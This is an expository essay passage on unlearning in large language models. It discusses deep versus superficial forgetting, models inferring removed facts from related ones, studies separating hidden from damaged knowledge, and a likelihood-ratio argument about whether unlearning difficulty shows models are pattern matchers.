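*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines unlearning as superficial if the target fact is gone but the remaining facts still imply it, and deep if they don't. For example, if a model is meant to forget that Ruth is Tom's grandmother but retains the facts that Ruth is Sam's mother and Sam is Tom's father, it can still derive the answer. Deep unlearning has to remove at least one of those facts too. If three pairs with no facts in common each imply the target, it has to remove at least three other facts. In such cases, even a system that stores every fact separately has to lose other knowledge for deep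 unlearning to succeed.

Researchers have since built broader tests of this kind. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) covers six kinds of inference that might lead back to a removed fact, such as following a chain of facts, using another name for the same thing, or ruling out the alternatives. *GONE* (2026) uses chains of two or three steps. Deep unlearning requires searching backwards for the facts that support the target, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out, whereas tests of editing follow the consequences of a new fact forwards.

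Language models can draw some inferences of this kind from evidence scattered across their training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between unnamed places and known cities. One of the places, "City 50337", was Paris, but the researchers never stated this in the training data. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances.

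After training, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to name each of the five hidden cities and say which country it was in and what people ate there. The model answered better than a baseline that mixed up the places, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Other models in the study learned a coin's bias from individual flips, or a function, such as dividing by 3 and rounding down, from individual input-output pairs.

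The results were unreliable, especially for the smaller model and for complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks both were tested on, but both models are now several generations old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with related findings, including that models can describe behaviour they were trained to show even when nobody had described it to them.

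A model that names Paris after unlearning may still have the answer stored, or may have worked it out from the city's distances to other cities, which identify it. Nothing else a model knows would let it work out a stranger's phone number, and a random guess at seven digits has a one in ten million chance of being right. So if a model gives the number after unlearning, and the test didn't supply it, the number was almost certainly still stored.

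A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of the foreign word for "desk", which you have to learn separately because nothing else implies it. In *Seq Rerun Truly Part Of You*, a later discussion of the essay, another reader contrasts his own first name with the fact that the heavier of two objects moving at the same speed has more kinetic energy. You can derive the second fact from physics but not his name, so being unable to recover such a name is no sign of poor understanding.

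### Telling the causes apart

The three causes of difficulty should leave different traces:

| Why the fact is hard to remove | Effect on other knowledge | Derivable and arbitrary facts |
|---|---|---|
| The method only hides the answer | Little, as long as training stops early | Both can come back |
| The fact shares structure with other knowledge | Removing it does damage, mostly where the overlap is greatest | Both are hard to remove cleanly |
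| The model can work the fact out again | None, unless the engineer also removes the facts that imply it | Only derivable facts come back |

The causes can occur together. A method may hide one part of a fact and damage another, while the model infers the rest.

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tried to distinguish hiding from damage. They drew a graph of 1,296 characters, places and other things from the Harry Potter books, with links between those that occur together, and a similar graph for US senators. Each prompt then got a score:

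score = Σ (times the prompt names an item) × 0.85^(steps from a central item)

A prompt that names one central character and one minor character two steps away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72. The researchers call this score entanglement, but they compute it from the text and the prompt, so it is only a proxy for shared structure inside a network.

They tested four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. Before unlearning, the models gave correct facts more often in response to prompts with higher scores, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which trained the models to continue the prompts with generic text, weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs made them negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, for both subjects and all four models.

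Shah and colleagues conclude that training on generic text mostly hides the answers, while gradient ascent damages the stored knowledge most where facts are best connected. They tested this by rewriting prompts to name more characters or senators without changing the question. The rewritten prompts raised correct answers from 11% to 69% after training on generic text, but lowered them from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent.

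This does separate the two methods, but there is a simpler explanation for gradient ascent. It trains the model to avoid text full of these names, so a prompt with more of them may just trigger the avoidance more strongly. The facts could still be intact. Looking at the weights would settle this, as it did in the small logical networks, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way.

### How much difficulty counts as evidence

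Compare two hypotheses about a language model. One is that it is a mere pattern matcher, which retrieves stored text or swaps fragments that behaved alike in training. The other is that it has connected beliefs and general procedures. Evidence favours one hypothesis only if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the other. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, tells us how much:

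new odds = old odds × P(evidence | pattern matcher) / P(evidence | connected beliefs)

Unlearning is difficult, but it would be difficult whether a model was a pattern matcher or had connected beliefs. In a pattern matcher with shared weights, changes would spill over and the same text might be stored in several ways. A model with connected beliefs would share its weights just as heavily, and it could also use its other beliefs to infer what someone had removed. People also find beliefs hard to drop, as the studies of retracted news reports show.

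Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that unlearning is difficult is 0.90 for a pattern matcher and 0.85 for a model with connected beliefs. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Someone who started at 50% for the pattern matcher should move to about 51% after seeing that unlearning is difficult.

Ten independent results of this strength would raise the odds to about 1.8 to 1, or 64%. But failures of unlearning are far from independent, because the methods resemble each other and each model uses the same weights for many facts, so ten papers may be reporting much the same thing.

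The example depends on the two probabilities being close, which is disputable. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay says he memorises as little as possible and derives the rest, so his knowledge would quickly become unrecoverable if someone plucked out pieces at random. Understanding might therefore make knowledge fairly easy to destroy. Lowering 0.85 to 0.60 to reflect this gives a ratio of 1.5 and moves the 50% to 60%, which supports the critic more than before, but still only weakly.

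The critic might also have a particular kind of pattern matcher in mind. If it is a lookup table with a row for each answer, unlearning should be easy, so difficulty would count against the critic's hypothesis.

### Patterns that would favour one side

The details of what a model loses and recovers could be much more informative. In one good experiment, researchers would teach a model two sets of invented facts, equally often and in equally varied wordings. One set would follow from other things the model knows, and the other would be arbitrary. Researchers would then remove both sets and see which facts come back. They would also need a second model that had learned everything except these facts. If the second model could answer questions about the derivable facts, it must have worked out the answers, because it was never taught them.

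The derivable facts should lie outside coverage in Chang and colleagues' sense, so that swapping familiar fragments couldn't produce them. Suppose the probability that only these facts come back is 0.1 for a pattern matcher and 0.6 for a model with connected beliefs. If that happens, the likelihood ratio is one to six, and someone who gave the pattern matcher a 50% probability should lower it to about 14%. If neither set came back, the critic would gain some support, provided the model could make the same inferences before unlearning.

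Another experiment could test whether accidental losses follow meaning or wording. A model might learn from separate texts that Ruth owns the only bakery in a village and that she sells the village's bread. It might also learn two unrelated facts about Ruth from one sentence. If removing the bakery fact damaged the model's knowledge of who sells the bread more than removing one unrelated fact damaged the other, the model had probably connected the bakery and bread facts by meaning. Wu and colleagues found in their work on paragraphs that closeness in the text matters, but they didn't compare it with logical connection.

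Researchers can also check whether making a model forget some examples of a skill makes it worse at others. If one mechanism handles all the examples, damage to it should affect them all, as removing a frequency did in the network that learned modular addition. If the model stores each answer separately, it should still get the other examples right. But it may also get them right because it learned a few exceptions while its general skill stayed intact.

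Zhang (2025), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to make models forget tasks by training them on random answers. When the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, the forgetting spread to new examples. On science questions and everyday physical reasoning, the models mostly forgot the examples used in training but still did well on very similar ones. A task's difficulty didn't predict whether the forgetting would spread.

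Models trained on random answers to science questions also began answering at random when asked whether one sentence followed from another, but they still answered other science questions correctly. We would not expect this if the models stored their knowledge of each task separately or relied on a single science skill. Probes could still do the tasks using the models' activations, including tasks to which the forgetting had spread, so the training seems to have changed how the models used their knowledge more than what they had stored.
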